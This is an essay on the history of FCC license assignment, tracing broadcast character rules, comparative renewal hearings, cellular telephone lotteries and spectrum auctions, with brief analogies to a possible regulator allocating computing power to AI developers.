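The Communications Act required every license holder to have a suitable character but did not define what that meant. Before 1986 the FCC could consider almost any misconduct, including antitrust violations and crimes unrelated to broadcasting. Serious misconduct could disqualify an applicant, while lesser misconduct could earn it a demerit in the comparison. The FCC also seemed to judge individual owners more harshly than corporations for misconduct outside broadcasting, and Mikva saw little justification for the difference.

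Demerits gave applicants a reason to investigate each other. Time's *Turning Off RKO's Licenses* (1987) reported that RKO's rivals hired detectives, who discovered General Tire's secret funds. The misconduct was real, but the search took years and revealed little about who would run a better television station.

In a 1986 policy statement, the FCC narrowed its character inquiry to whether an applicant was likely to tell it the truth and obey its rules. It still considered violations of the Communications Act and FCC rules, as well as dishonesty toward the agency. Outside broadcasting, it would generally consider only misconduct that a court or another agency had already established, such as fraud against the government or a crime involving dishonesty. It also still considered antitrust violations connected with broadcasting, and in 1990 it added all felony convictions.

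The FCC also stopped giving demerits for character. An applicant either met the minimum requirement or was disqualified. This makes sense for honesty, because a regulator that relies on what applicants tell it cannot safely accept a dishonest one, even one with better plans. A false report is also hard to weigh against hours of local programming. The drawback is that an applicant with a spotless record gained no advantage over one that barely passed.

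Broadcasters could still lose their licenses for failing to meet the requirement. *Contemporary Media, Inc., et al. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Garland, 2000) upheld the revocation of three companies' licenses after their sole owner was convicted of sexually abusing children and the companies misled the FCC about his role at the stations.

### Paying challengers to withdraw

RKO gave up its Boston channel in 1982 and sold the station's physical assets for $24 million. It kept its New York station with help from Congress, which passed a law that year giving a new five-year license to any VHF television station that moved to a state with no VHF station. RKO moved its station's license across the Hudson River to Secaucus, New Jersey, and the FCC had to renew it without deciding whether the company was fit to hold it.

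In Los Angeles, RKO and Fidelity tried to settle. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported a plan for Westinghouse, another broadcaster, to take over the station, paying RKO $215 million and Fidelity's 52 shareholders $95 million. The shareholders, who had never run the station, would have received an average of about $1.8 million each. The FCC's judge, Edward Kuhlmann, rejected the plan in 1986, ruling that RKO could not dispose of the station until the FCC had decided whether RKO was qualified to hold a license (Los Angeles Times, *Judge Rejects RKO Deal to Sell KHJ-TV*). Without such a rule, a broadcaster accused of misconduct could sell its stations at full price and escape the main penalty.

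In August 1987 Kuhlmann found RKO unfit to keep the Los Angeles station and thirteen others. He wrote that no earlier FCC case had presented comparable dishonesty. He also found that RKO's radio networks had overcharged advertisers on 55 percent of their invoices over 17 months in 1983 and 1984. According to the Los Angeles Times' *RKO Appeals Revocation of Its Broadcast Licenses* (1987), RKO replied that it had discovered the overbilling itself and reported it to the FCC. Time estimated that the company's broadcasting assets, worth at least $750 million, could lose 90 percent of their value without the licenses.

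RKO appealed but kept negotiating. In December it agreed to sell two radio stations in the Washington area for about $22.3 million, in a deal that would pay competing applicants about $10.4 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *RKO General agreed to settle license challenges* (1987). In July 1988 the FCC chose settlement over a final ruling on RKO's fitness. In *Statement on Settlement Agreement of RKO Broadcast Properties*, Quello (1988) considered this reasonable because the cases were so complicated and long. Fidelity had promised Los Angeles a locally owned station, but after 23 years RKO sold the station to another large media company, the Walt Disney Company. RKO sold its other stations over the next few years.

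Settlements saved time but encouraged weak challenges. Suppose a license holder expects to spend $3 million on a hearing that it will almost certainly win. It would save money by paying the challenger $1 million to withdraw, so someone could file an application just to collect the payment.

The FCC had recognized by 1970 that applicants might challenge a license renewal just to be paid to withdraw. A footnote to its policy statement that year barred nearly all payments to challengers, even for their expenses, and ruled out mergers between the competing applicants. This ban ended with the rest of the policy in 1971. A separate law from 1960 limited payments between competing applicants to their legitimate expenses, but Congress removed that limit in the early 1980s. In 1989 the FCC barred payments to renewal challengers who withdrew before the judge's initial decision, and limited payments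 to those who withdrew later to their legitimate and prudent expenses. The new rule still let honest challengers withdraw, but it removed the profit from doing so.

### The end of comparative renewals

Congress abolished comparative renewals in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which also extended license terms to eight years. The FCC must now renew a broadcast license if the station has served the public interest, committed no serious violations and shown no pattern of abuse through lesser ones. It cannot consider a rival unless it first refuses the renewal. Pastore had proposed essentially this process in 1969, and MacKinnon had said that Congress would have to change the statute to enact it.

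The case for abolishing the hearings was strong by then. They cost millions of dollars and almost never replaced a license holder on the merits. Even the FCC had told Congress that comparing one applicant's record with another's proposals was "conceptually unsatisfactory".

Supporters of the challenges could reply that the threat influenced broadcasters even when the challenger lost. A broadcaster might have produced more local news to earn a renewal expectancy, a benefit that wouldn't appear in the list of winners. But there is little evidence of how large this effect was. Johnson, who wanted more competition for licenses, admitted in 1970 that the WHDH decision had a mixed effect on programming.

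Listeners could also challenge a station without applying for its license, by filing a petition to deny, which asked the FCC to refuse the station's renewal. Black residents of Jackson, Mississippi, and the United Church of Christ filed one against WLBT, a television station they accused of discriminating against Black viewers. In 1969 the D.C. Circuit threw out the station's renewal, and a mostly Black-owned company eventually won the channel. The 1996 law kept petitions to deny, but a group that wanted a station's license could no longer ask the FCC to compare it with the current owner.

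## Cellular telephone licenses and the move to lotteries

The FCC stopped comparing applicants for most cellular telephone licenses in 1984, twelve years before Congress ended comparative renewals in broadcasting. It had divided the country into 306 metropolitan and 428 rural markets, with two licenses in each, or 1,468 in all. According to Hazlett, the FCC used hearings for the first 30 markets, between 1982 and 1984, and lotteries for the other 1,408 licenses.

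A cellular system divides a city into small cells, each with its own low-power transmitter. Because the signals don't travel far, the system can reuse the same frequencies in other cells, and a computer transfers each call between cells as the caller moves. GAO's *Concerns About Competition in the Cellular Telephone Service Industry* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, traces the idea to AT&T's Bell Laboratories in 1947. The FCC set aside frequencies for mobile services in 1970 but did not settle on two carriers per market until 1981. It initially reserved one license for a local telephone company and the other for an applicant with no ties to one, hoping the two would compete.

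The telephone company's license seldom led to a contest. Usually only one company was eligible, and when several were, the FCC found that they often settled and filed a single application. Most contests were over the other license.

### Hearings for the thirty largest markets

The FCC tried to make cellular hearings quicker than broadcast hearings. It set a single filing date for all 30 markets, so that late applicants could not hold up a case, and it replaced most live testimony with written evidence. Tollin and Kirk give the average length of each stage.

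| Stage completed | Days since filing | Days for this stage |
|---|---|---|
| FCC designates the applications for hearing | 304 | 304 |
| Hearing record closes | 514 | 210 |
| Judge issues an initial decision | 606 | 92 |
| FCC grants a construction permit | 752 | 146 |

Cases heard in the written format took about 15 months after designation, compared with the FCC's estimate of three to five years or more for a routine broadcast contest. Tollin and Kirk, however, thought the format had achieved little. The longest stage came before the hearing began, so a faster hearing could save only part of the time. The FCC also had more than 700 markets left to license, and it later called comparative hearings "unacceptably complex, costly, and slow".

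Each applicant drew a map of the area it would serve and designed a system of cells to cover it. When several capable companies proposed similar systems, small differences in design could decide the case. The trade newspaper RCR Wireless reported that the Los Angeles license went to an applicant that proposed 24 cells rather than 23.

By February 1984 the commissioners themselves doubted that such differences mattered. They upheld their judges' choices in Chicago and Pittsburgh but rejected system design as a basis for comparison, saying that any of the applicants could provide cellular service and redesign its system as demand changed. Commissioner Quello agreed with the choice of winners but objected to this reasoning. He conceded that comparative hearings were often wasteful and "at times, exasperating", but thought the FCC should keep them until it had something better. In his view, a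 hearing only had to support a reasoned judgment that one applicant would probably provide better service.

Quello's standard was reasonable, but the FCC could not tell much about an applicant's future service from its design if the applicant could change the design after winning. The FCC could have held winners to their designs, but then they would have had more trouble adapting to a market that nobody yet understood.

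### What the delay cost

The best-known estimate of the cost of delay is much too large to blame on the hearings. *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum*, a 1993 article by FCC staff members Kwerel and Williams, cites a study by Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelly that estimated that the regulatory delay in starting cellular service cost the U.S. economy more than $86 billion.

An estimate of this kind compares what happened with what would have happened if service had started earlier. The result depends on when service could have begun, how quickly customers would have signed up and how much they would have valued it. The industry had about 7.6 million subscribers at the end of 1991, and the average monthly bill that year was about $74. That works out to about $6.7 billion a year, so $86 billion is nearly 13 years of spending at that rate. An estimate that high has to include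 many years of lost service or benefits worth far more than customers paid.

Most of the delay came from the FCC's slow decisions about which frequencies to use and how many carriers to allow. It set aside the frequencies in 1970 and granted the first licenses thirteen years later, in 1983. The hearings averaged about two years, so choosing among applicants instantly would have removed only a small part of the delay.

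### Two arguments for a lottery

Congress authorized lotteries in 1981 and amended the law in 1982, after refusing the FCC's request for power to hold auctions. The amended law required lotteries for mass media licenses to favor applicants who would diversify ownership. Congress did not require this preference for telephone services, because telephone companies do not control what passes over their lines.

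Blake describes two groups that supported lotteries for different reasons. One was the many members of Congress who still trusted the government to judge applicants but saw little point in long hearings to separate the best two or three. They followed Judge Harold Leventhal, who had suggested that hearings might help find a group of strong applicants, and that a lottery could then choose among them just as well as more hearings could, and more cheaply.

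Mark Fowler, whom President Ronald Reagan chose to lead the FCC, doubted that officials should be choosing licensees at all. He called television a toaster with pictures, meaning partly that the government had no more reason to regulate it than toasters, except on technical matters. Fowler preferred auctions because he thought the highest bidder would make the best use of the frequencies, but a lottery at least took the choice away from officials.

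Leventhal's and Fowler's arguments call for different lotteries. If 20 companies wanted a license, the regulator under Leventhal's approach would compare them all and draw one name from the best three. Under Fowler's, it would draw from all 20 and then check that the winner met the minimum requirements. The FCC took Fowler's approach, so it did not have to examine the losers, but applicants had no reason to do more than the minimum. A compute regulator that wanted to reward safety would need something closer to Leventhal's approach, although developers would then dispute who made the final group.

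### Changing the method after companies had applied

In October 1983 the FCC proposed lotteries for every market below the top 30. Companies had already applied in the 31st to 90th largest markets, expecting hearings. The FCC adopted the plan for those markets anyway in April 1984.

Quello (1984), in *Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello Dissenting in Part*, called this unreasonable. Preparing an application for a detailed comparison took much more work than qualifying for a lottery. He wrote that companies that had trusted the FCC's assurances had spent large sums "to speculate in ping-pong balls". He also thought his colleagues were so eager to hold lotteries that they were ignoring real differences among the applicants. But he accepted lotteries for smaller markets, where the systems would be simpler and nobody had applied yet.

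California Portaphone had applied for the Fresno cellular license before the FCC proposed switching to lotteries, and it lost the lottery. It challenged the lottery in the D.C. Circuit case *Maxcell Telecom Plus, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1987). Judge Robert Bork weighed the harm to Portaphone from changing the rules against the harm to the public from keeping the old ones, and ruled for the FCC.

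Portaphone complained that it had paid for a detailed application it no longer needed. Bork answered that the lottery had saved the company the much larger cost of lawyers and expert witnesses at a hearing. Portaphone also said it would have applied in more cities if it had known applications would be cheap, but Bork considered this claim speculative.

Bork also thought the company could not claim to be surprised, because the FCC had said in 1981 that future events might require a lottery. Quello had cited the same page of the 1981 order as one of the FCC's assurances that it would not use one. Bork's answer about costs is also rather weak, since a company that expected to win on its merits would gladly have paid for the hearing.

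Portaphone's broadest argument was that the 1945 *Ashbacker* decision gave it a right to a comparative hearing. Bork held that *Ashbacker* required only that the FCC use the same procedures for everyone seeking the same license. All the Fresno applicants had faced the same lottery, so the FCC had complied.

In 1971 the same court had used *Ashbacker* to strike down the FCC's policy on broadcast renewals. But that policy favored existing license holders over challengers, whereas the lottery treated every applicant alike. By 1984 Congress had also expressly authorized lotteries and approved a backlog of applications as one reason for holding them. *Maxcell* therefore let the FCC switch between two methods that Congress had already allowed. It would not help a compute regulator whose statute provided only for hearings.

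Applicants who had already lost a hearing could not benefit from the move to lotteries. In *Celcom Communications Corporation of Georgia v. Federal Communications Commission*, a losing company cited the later move in challenging the hearing criteria. The court said the company should have challenged the criteria when the FCC adopted them.

The prospect of a lottery also persuaded many rivals to settle. They could take a guaranteed share in a partnership instead of a small chance at the whole license, and each market had few applicants because they had all filed expecting expensive hearings. The D.C. Circuit found that applicants had settled in all but two of the 31st to 90th markets. GAO's statement that the FCC never held a lottery in these markets is slightly wrong, since Fresno had one. Bork counted the settlements as a benefit of the lottery.

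### Nearly 400,000 entries

In the remaining markets, nobody had applied before the FCC announced the lotteries, and applications rose dramatically. Each U.S. citizen could enter once per market. The FCC required entrants to show that they had the money and technical ability to build and run a telephone system.

This second requirement was meant to keep out people who only wanted to gamble, but firms known as application mills soon began selling standard applications, with engineering plans and financial documents, at a modest price. Kwerel and Williams note that the FCC charged no application fee until 1987 and only $230 in 1993. Hazlett writes that thousands of would-be telephone companies appeared and that the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications.

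People rushed to apply because a chance at a license was worth more than the cost of an application. Suppose a license will resell for $1 million and an application costs $1,000. With 100 entrants, each has a chance worth $10,000, so more people will enter. Entry stops being worthwhile only at about 1,000 entrants, who together will have spent $1 million, the full value of the license. A few applicants at a hearing might waste a similar sum on lawyers, but the lottery spread the spending among many more people.

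In a 1993 article, Hazlett and the economist Robert Michaels used the cellular lotteries to study this kind of rent-seeking. They estimated that applicants had wasted between $500 million and $1 billion, or $1,250 to $2,500 for each of the 400,000 applications. Even if the $230 fee had been paid on every application, fees would have totaled only $92 million, so most of the estimated waste must have been private spending, such as payments to the people who prepared applications.

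Hazlett adds that the Treasury lost several times as much by giving the licenses away. That money went from the public to the winners, so it was not a loss to the economy as a whole, but the work that went into losing applications was. The comparison also suggests that entrants spent well below the full value of the licenses, so less was wasted than the simple arithmetic predicts. The limit of one entry per person may be part of the reason.

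Some entrants looked for ways around that limit. The FCC had banned alliances among some of the entrants in a market because such alliances could improve their members' odds. Between July 1988 and January 1989, a firm called The Cellular Corporation prepared thousands of rural applications, and people connected with it signed "risk-sharing" agreements. In a simple agreement of this kind, ten entrants promise to divide the license equally if any of them wins. Each is then ten times as likely to win a share, but that share is only a tenth of the license.

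An FCC judge, Walter Miller, found in December 1992 that the participants had set out to evade the rules, and he dismissed their applications. RCR Wireless' *FCC Grants RSA Permits Once Called Lottery Scam* reports that the commissioners reversed him several years later and granted 19 of the applications. They accepted that the participants' agreements had broken the rules but did not think this justified dismissing the applications or revoking licenses. One lawyer recalled that the judge had wondered whether the participants expected the scheme to be too big for the FCC to punish.

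### Disputes after the draw

Lotteries reduced the average time from application to award. RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report* gives the FCC's own figures of 720 days for hearings and 412 for lotteries. Part of the difference may reflect the markets involved, since the FCC held its cellular hearings for the largest cities, where applicants had the most to gain.

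Quello had warned in 1984 that losers would file petitions against the winner and delay service. Blake writes that disputes were at one point holding up a third of the rural licenses, and he concludes that lotteries were not much faster or cheaper than hearings. The FCC no longer had to decide who was best, but it still had to decide whether the winner was qualified and had followed the rules. Every loser had a reason to challenge the winner, because a disqualification could give the others another chance. Some could also hope that the winner would pay them to withdraw.

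Even a lottery with few entrants could take years to settle. Only five applicants entered the one for Portland, Maine, but ten years and four FCC orders later, nobody had a final grant. The FCC had used the draw to rank the entrants. It sent back one application because the proposed signal would have reached too far into a neighboring market, and that applicant went to court.

A few rural licenses took even longer. The D.C. Circuit (2003) describes six that were still pending in the mid-1990s, after the FCC had disqualified the original winners or they had withdrawn. The FCC let cellular companies in adjacent areas serve these markets in the meantime. In April 1999 it dismissed the remaining applications, some of which were more than ten years old, because Congress had ended the lotteries.

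In 2000 Congress also intervened in three of the disputed markets, directing the FCC to reinstate the original lottery winners in Monroe, Florida; Goodhue, Minnesota; and Bradford, Pennsylvania. The law, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Improved cellular service in rural areas*, lists the three partnerships and the dates in 1989 and 1990 on which the FCC had drawn them. Other entrants then brought a $148 million class action accusing the FCC of breaking a contract by failing to hold new draws for seven rural licenses (Gregson, 2001, *Lawsuit seeks $148M from FCC for reneging on lottery procedures*). In 2002 the FCC still had four rural markets to license.

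These were rare exceptions among 428 rural markets. By July 1992, according to GAO, every metropolitan market had cellular service and every rural market had at least one operating system. The lotteries also did what Fowler wanted in the ordinary case. A commissioner could not steer a license to a friend by giving one criterion more weight, as critics suspected had happened in broadcasting, because there were no criteria to weigh.

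### Resale and the final owners

Many lottery winners had no intention of running a telephone company. Blake writes that they routinely sold their licenses as soon as possible to companies that did. These private sales therefore largely determined who would provide the service, and the lottery winners kept the proceeds.

Resale corrected many of the lottery's mistakes, but it took time and money. A company that wanted to build a regional network had to negotiate with many winners, and Kwerel and Strack point out that any of them could hold out for a higher price. They also report that customers paid about the same whether their carrier had received its license free or bought it from someone else. Carriers charged what the market would bear, so the savings from a free license went to whoever had won it.

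The sales also weakened the FCC's plan for competition. The FCC had reserved one license in each market for a company with no ties to the telephone industry, but the restriction applied only to the first award. GAO found that telephone companies from other areas often bought these licenses. Two carriers might then compete in one city and be partners in another, which some economists thought would make them less likely to compete hard on price.

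Soon after the FCC adopted its cellular lottery, Kwerel and Felker questioned the value of both hearings and lotteries in an FCC staff paper, *Using Auctions to Select FCC Licensees* (1985). They compared ways of assigning new channels, assuming that eligibility rules and license terms stayed the same. They argued that in most cases the same company would end up with the license under any method, so the methods differed mainly in the cost of assigning it. An auction would cost the FCC and society less because having to pay for a license would discourage casual applicants.

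The cellular lotteries supported much of this argument. Applicants spent money on hundreds of thousands of applications, and many of the licenses then went to established telephone companies. The argument is weaker when the government cares about more than who will pay the most for a license. If a regulator awarded compute to a careful developer and allowed free resale, a less careful developer could buy it.

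## Spectrum auctions from 1994 and their extension to broadcasting

FCC staff members recommended auctions in 1985. Leo Herzel, a student at the University of Chicago, had already proposed selling licenses to the highest bidder in 1951, in *"Public Interest" and the Market in Color Television Regulation*. He drew on a book about how a socialist economy could use prices. Dallas Smythe, an FCC chief economist, dismissed the proposal as the kind of thing economists amuse themselves with. The economist Ronald Coase, who later won a Nobel Prize, found this reply so weak that he decided Herzel must be right.

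Coase made the case in a 1959 article on the FCC. The U.S. Supreme Court had reasoned in 1943 that the government had to control the use of frequencies because there were too few for everyone. Coase answered that almost everything people use is limited, and that buyers and sellers usually settle who gets it. Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, quote his comparison of a frequency to a field that one person wants for wheat and another for parking. The law prevents that conflict by giving someone an exclusive right to the land. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, stress his next point, that owners could then trade. For example, a station could pay its neighbor to accept more interference, or buy it out.

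Coase wanted prices to determine both how a frequency was used and who held it. In a passage that opens the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), he asks why the FCC should choose among the police, a taxi service, an oil company and a film studio that wants to contact its stars. When Congress eventually allowed auctions, the FCC still decided what each band was for, and bidding replaced only its choice among applicants.

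### Why Congress waited until 1993

Coase thought the government had made a mistake because nobody had seriously considered using prices. Hazlett lists evidence that makes this hard to believe, at least for the later decades. In 1932, the House of Representatives passed a bill to charge license fees. In 1958, the year before Coase's article, a congressman introduced a bill to auction television licenses. President Jimmy Carter called for auctions in 1979, and from 1981 the FCC and the White House budget office asked for them almost every year.

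Congress's rejection of property rights in the 1927 law also seems to have been deliberate. An Illinois court had just protected the Chicago Tribune's radio station from a newcomer encroaching on its signal, treating the frequency much like property. Senator Dill later wrote that Congress had acted to prevent private ownership of wavelengths. But nobody was proposing auctions yet, so this shows only that Congress knew about property rights and did not want them.

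Others defended free licenses as sound policy. On this "public trustee" theory, a broadcaster that received its channel free owed the public something in return, and a government that sold channels would lose its control over what stations did. Economists replied that the government could sell a license with duties written into it, much as a city attaches conditions to a taxi license. Hazlett thinks they overlooked a legal obstacle. The First Amendment prevents the government from imposing such duties on a newspaper, and the courts allowed them for broadcasters partly because the licenses were a scarce privilege that the government gave away. In a 1974 case over a buyer's plan to change the format of a classical music station, the D.C. Circuit justified the FCC's interest in programming by pointing out that license holders paid nothing for their channels.

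Free licenses therefore gave the FCC some control that auctions might have removed, but the public seems to have gained little from it. The economist Harvey Levin found that licensing policy seemed to protect the industry's profits rather than produce diverse or high-quality programs. Henry Geller, a former FCC general counsel who had once championed the system, came to regard its handling of renewals as a failure. Nor does the theory easily explain why Congress also refused to allow auctions for cellular licenses, which the FCC awarded by lottery. Telephone companies had no programs to supervise, and a lottery gave the FCC no more control over the winner than a sale would have.

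Hazlett's own explanation is a political bargain. Scarce licenses earned their holders extra profits, which economists call rents. Levin estimated that rents made up about 80 percent of the profits of stations on the VHF band, the most valuable television channels. Officials could threaten that income without issuing an order that a court might strike down. Hazlett compares the arrangement to the brewer Coors's contracts with its wholesalers. The beer spoiled if mishandled, and Coors could not watch every wholesaler, so it gave them lucrative territories that it could take away at will.

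There is some direct evidence of such threats. In 1987 John Dingell, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the FCC, defended the Fairness Doctrine, a rule requiring stations to cover controversial issues fairly. He said that if broadcasters escaped it, he would be tempted to test their love of competition, perhaps by making them pay for their frequencies. In early 1996, three network executives reported that Senator Bob Dole had asked why he should give them a "$40 billion giveaway" when they were hurting his approval ratings on Medicare. Dole denied linking licenses to news coverage.

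The bargain also explains the lotteries. A lottery threatened broadcasters' free licenses much less than an auction would have, because it did not establish that the value of a license belonged to the Treasury.

Hazlett's theory is hard to test against the public trustee theory, however, because lawmakers who sincerely believed in public trusteeship would also have voted to exempt broadcasters from auctions. Moss and Fein argue that the Congress of 1927 was sincere. In their reading of the debates, lawmakers feared that a market would put a powerful political medium in the hands of a few owners. They also ask why Congress did not regulate every industry this way if self-interest was reason enough. Their evidence comes from the 1920s, though. Hazlett's bargain fits the 1980s best, because a fear of concentrated political influence can't explain why Congress refused to auction telephone licenses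 in those years.

### What changed in 1993

In September 1991 Dingell called the budget officials who wanted auctions "unthinking dunderheads". By May 1993 he was backing a plan to raise $7.2 billion from them over five years. Hazlett gives five reasons for the change in Congress:

- The plan exempted broadcasters.
- It included preferences for small businesses and other favored groups.
- The revenue would reduce the federal deficit.
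- A 1992 law on cable television had given broadcasters much of what they wanted and left them poorly placed to complain.
- The new Democratic president, Bill Clinton, was unusually deferential to the Democrats who ran the committees.

According to Hazlett, the first three could have applied in any year, so the last two must explain most of the timing. Cellular licenses had also become more valuable than broadcast licenses. Estimates for 1990 valued those in metropolitan areas at about $80 billion, compared with $11.5 billion for all radio and television licenses.

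The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1993 gave the FCC authority, initially for five years, to auction new licenses for services that charged subscribers. This authority did not cover renewals or ordinary radio and television. Congress also told the FCC to make sure that small businesses, rural telephone companies and companies owned by women or minorities won some of the licenses.

### Bidding in rounds

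A mobile telephone company usually wants licenses in many places, and the value of each license depends on which others it can get. The cellular lotteries had scattered licenses among hundreds of winners. Hazlett cites an FCC estimate that by 1992 the companies trying to assemble national networks had probably spent more than $1 billion on brokers' fees alone.

The FCC mainly used the simultaneous multiple-round auction, which offers all the licenses at once. Each company first pays a deposit, which limits how much it can bid for. In every round, companies bid on whichever licenses they like. The FCC then announces the highest bid on each license, and any new bid in the next round must exceed it by at least a set amount. A company that neither holds enough high bids nor makes new ones loses some of its right to bid, so companies can't wait until the end to bid. The auction closes for all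 the licenses together when a round passes without a new bid on any of them.

Suppose three companies want two similar licenses, A and B. After the first round, the high bid is $12 million on A and $8 million on B, and the third company has been outbid. If the minimum increase is 10 percent, it must bid at least $13.2 million for A but only $8.8 million for B, so it bids on B. As companies keep switching to the cheaper license, the two prices move closer together. If the FCC had sold A first, the company would have had to decide how much to bid for it without knowing the price of B.

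The design has a weakness when licenses are worth more together than separately. A company that needs both A and B might bid heavily on both, win only A, and have little use for it.

Bidding on the first ten licenses, for national paging services, opened on July 25, 1994, and ended four days later. The table uses Hazlett's figures to give the results of that auction and several later ones. Broadband PCS was the generation of mobile telephone service that came after cellular, and the FCC divided its frequencies into blocks.

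| Licenses | Bidding | Number sold | Rounds | Winning bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National paging | July 1994 | 10 | 47 | $617 million |
| Broadband PCS, A and B blocks | December 1994 – March 1995 | 99 | 112 | $7.02 billion |
| Broadband PCS, C block | December 1995 – May 1996 | 493 | 184 | $9.27 billion |
| C block licenses sold again after defaults | July 1996 | 18 | 25 | $697 million |
| Broadband PCS, D, E and F blocks | August 1996 – January 1997 | 1,479 | 276 | $2.52 billion |
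| Wireless communications services | April 1997 | 128 | 29 | $13.6 million |

An auction awards a license to the company that expects to earn the most from it, and that company may be wrong. Hazlett and colleagues note that the paging licenses never proved profitable, because cellular telephones were about to displace pagers.

### The C block

The FCC set the C block aside for small companies and let firms that qualified as small businesses pay for their licenses in installments on favorable terms. The C block covered half as much spectrum as the A and B blocks combined but brought in about $2.25 billion more. A few months later, the D, E and F blocks, which together covered as much spectrum as the C block, sold for little more than a quarter of its price. Those licenses were smaller, which made each less useful, but that alone would hardly explain so large a gap.

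Credit gave bidders a reason to overbid. Suppose a company bids $100 million for a license and pays $10 million up front. If the license turns out to be worth $150 million, the company keeps it and gains $50 million. If it turns out to be worth $60 million, the company can stop paying and lose only its $10 million. A company paying cash would lose $40 million, so it would bid more carefully.

Winners began defaulting almost at once. Hazlett's total for the C block excludes $874 million in bids on which they defaulted. The FCC re-auctioned 18 licenses in July 1996, and winners defaulted on another $214 million. Some of the remaining companies filed for bankruptcy protection from their debts, and in October 1997 the FCC relaxed the payment schedules to prevent more defaults. The auctions had selected the companies most willing to promise money, which were not necessarily able to pay it or build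 a network.

### Discounts and the companies behind them

A bidding credit is a discount on the winning bid. It helps a favored bidder without making the government its lender. In the 2014–15 auction of mobile frequencies called AWS-3, companies with average revenues of up to $40 million a year received 15 percent off, and those with up to $15 million received 25 percent off. A company with the 25 percent discount that wins with a bid of $100 million pays $75 million, so it can beat a large rival willing to pay $95 million.

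The discount also gives large companies a reason to bid through small ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum* (2025) describes the biggest dispute of this kind. Northstar and SNR each certified revenues low enough for the 25 percent credit, and together they won 702 of the 1,611 licenses sold, with bids totaling more than $13 billion. DISH, a large satellite television company, supplied about 98 percent of that money, held an 85 percent interest in each company, and had contracts to manage building and running their networks.

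Eight other parties objected. In August 2015 the FCC found that DISH controlled both companies and refused them credits worth about $3.3 billion. They could have kept all their licenses by paying full price, but they paid for about 500 and defaulted on 197, including one in New York for which they had bid $1.3 billion. The FCC charged them an interim penalty of 15 percent, or about $516 million, and made them liable for any shortfall when it sold the licenses again. The D.C. Circuit found the refusal reasonable in 2017 but sent the case back so the companies could try to fix the problem. They rewrote their agreements with DISH, the FCC refused the credits again, and the court upheld that decision in 2022.

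This resembles the integration credit, which investors had claimed through owners who contributed almost nothing. Blake had drawn the same comparison in 1994, when critics were already warning that powerful companies would control favored bidders by investing in them. The AWS-3 case was easier for the FCC because it could examine contracts and loans rather than judge an applicant's intentions, such as whether a retired dentist really meant to move to Delaware. The case was still not settled until 2023, when the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear it. If a compute regulator gave a discount to developers with good safety records, a larger developer could similarly finance one of them, and the regulator would have to find out who controlled the computing power afterwards.

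### Auctions reach broadcasting

By the end of 1995, auctions were raising billions of dollars from telephone companies, and broadcasters had to explain why they should still receive licenses free. The FCC was preparing to give every existing television station a second license for digital broadcasting. Estimates of the value of these roughly 1,500 licenses ran from $12.5 billion to $70 billion. Congress nevertheless confirmed in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 that the stations would not have to pay. In July 1996, the House rejected a proposal to auction television licenses by 408 votes to 16. Broadcasters made some concessions during the debate, including violence ratings, and the FCC began requiring three hours of educational children's programs a week.

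Congress extended auctions to commercial radio and television in the Balanced Budget Act of August 1997. The FCC now had to hold an auction when rival companies applied for a new station. The exceptions included noncommercial stations and the digital licenses that Congress had just promised to existing broadcasters. Hazlett points out that few valuable channels were left to sell and concludes that Congress had authorized broadcast auctions in a form that would "not much matter".

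The freeze on hearings that followed *Bechtel* had left applicants waiting since February 1994. For applications filed before July 1997, Congress let the FCC choose between hearings and auctions, allowed only the existing applicants to bid, and gave them 180 days to settle under relaxed rules. About 150 proceedings were still unresolved when that period ended.

### The 1998 order

In August 1998 the FCC decided to auction the licenses in all the leftover cases. Its most persuasive reason was that it no longer had usable criteria for comparing applicants. It would have had to give a new weight to each factor that had once added to the integration credit, and then defend the result in court. Commenters could not agree on what the new criteria should be. The criteria would also have applied only to the leftover cases, since later applicants would go to auction anyway.

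The FCC also argued that auctions would bring new stations on the air sooner, give each channel to the company that valued it most, and recover some of the channel's value for the public. It had told Congress in 1997 that auctions were cheaper and more efficient than any of its earlier methods.

Many applicants complained that they had spent heavily to prepare for hearings. The FCC replied that most of them had applied after the freeze, when they knew the criteria would have to change. Those who had applied earlier could not have the contest they expected, because the court had made it illegal. The FCC maintained, as it had in the Fresno cellular case, that filing an application did not create a right to a particular procedure. It offered to refund hearing fees but not lawyers' bills.

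Part of the FCC's answer was a prediction that winning bids would reflect what applicants had already spent on hearings, so those costs would not put anyone at an unfair disadvantage. This argument was weak, because past spending does not change what a station will earn and a sensible bidder would ignore it. The rule against new bidders offered better protection, because less competition should mean lower prices.

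Fewer than ten of the cases had reached a judge's decision before *Bechtel*. The FCC auctioned those too, reasoning that even a finished record would need new evidence or at least new arguments once the criteria changed. Congress had not authorized auctions for contests over license renewals, so the FCC kept hearings for the few still pending and let the applicants present whatever evidence they thought relevant.

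### Objections to selling licenses

Blake set out the main objections in 1994, within months of the first auctions. He feared that they would favor the richest companies, which might overpay for frequencies to keep them away from innovative rivals. Hearings and lotteries were no better at keeping licenses from rich companies, which could buy them from the winners, so an auction may only bring the purchase forward. But this argument doesn't help a newcomer who can't afford to bid. In a discussion published as the Technology Policy Institute's *30 Years of Auctions* (2024), Becky Tangren of the cable industry's trade association made a similar complaint on behalf of factories, colleges and farms that want small private networks. She suggested smaller licenses and more shared frequencies.

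Blake also objected that the size of a bid is no guide to the quality of the service. Supporters of auctions answered that the government could set high entry standards and tough performance requirements, then let any company that met them bid. Blake accepted the logic but did not expect the FCC to do it. Congress had told the agency to design its auctions around the public interest rather than revenue, and he thought it was already too intent on raising money. The objection came up again in 1998, when some commenters warned that broadcasters who bought their licenses would neglect small communities. The FCC answered that Congress had already settled the question, and that it was "far from clear" that the winner of an auction had less reason to serve its community than the winner of a hearing. This was a reasonable answer, given how often winners of hearings had broken their promises, but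 the FCC offered no evidence about stations that had bought their licenses.

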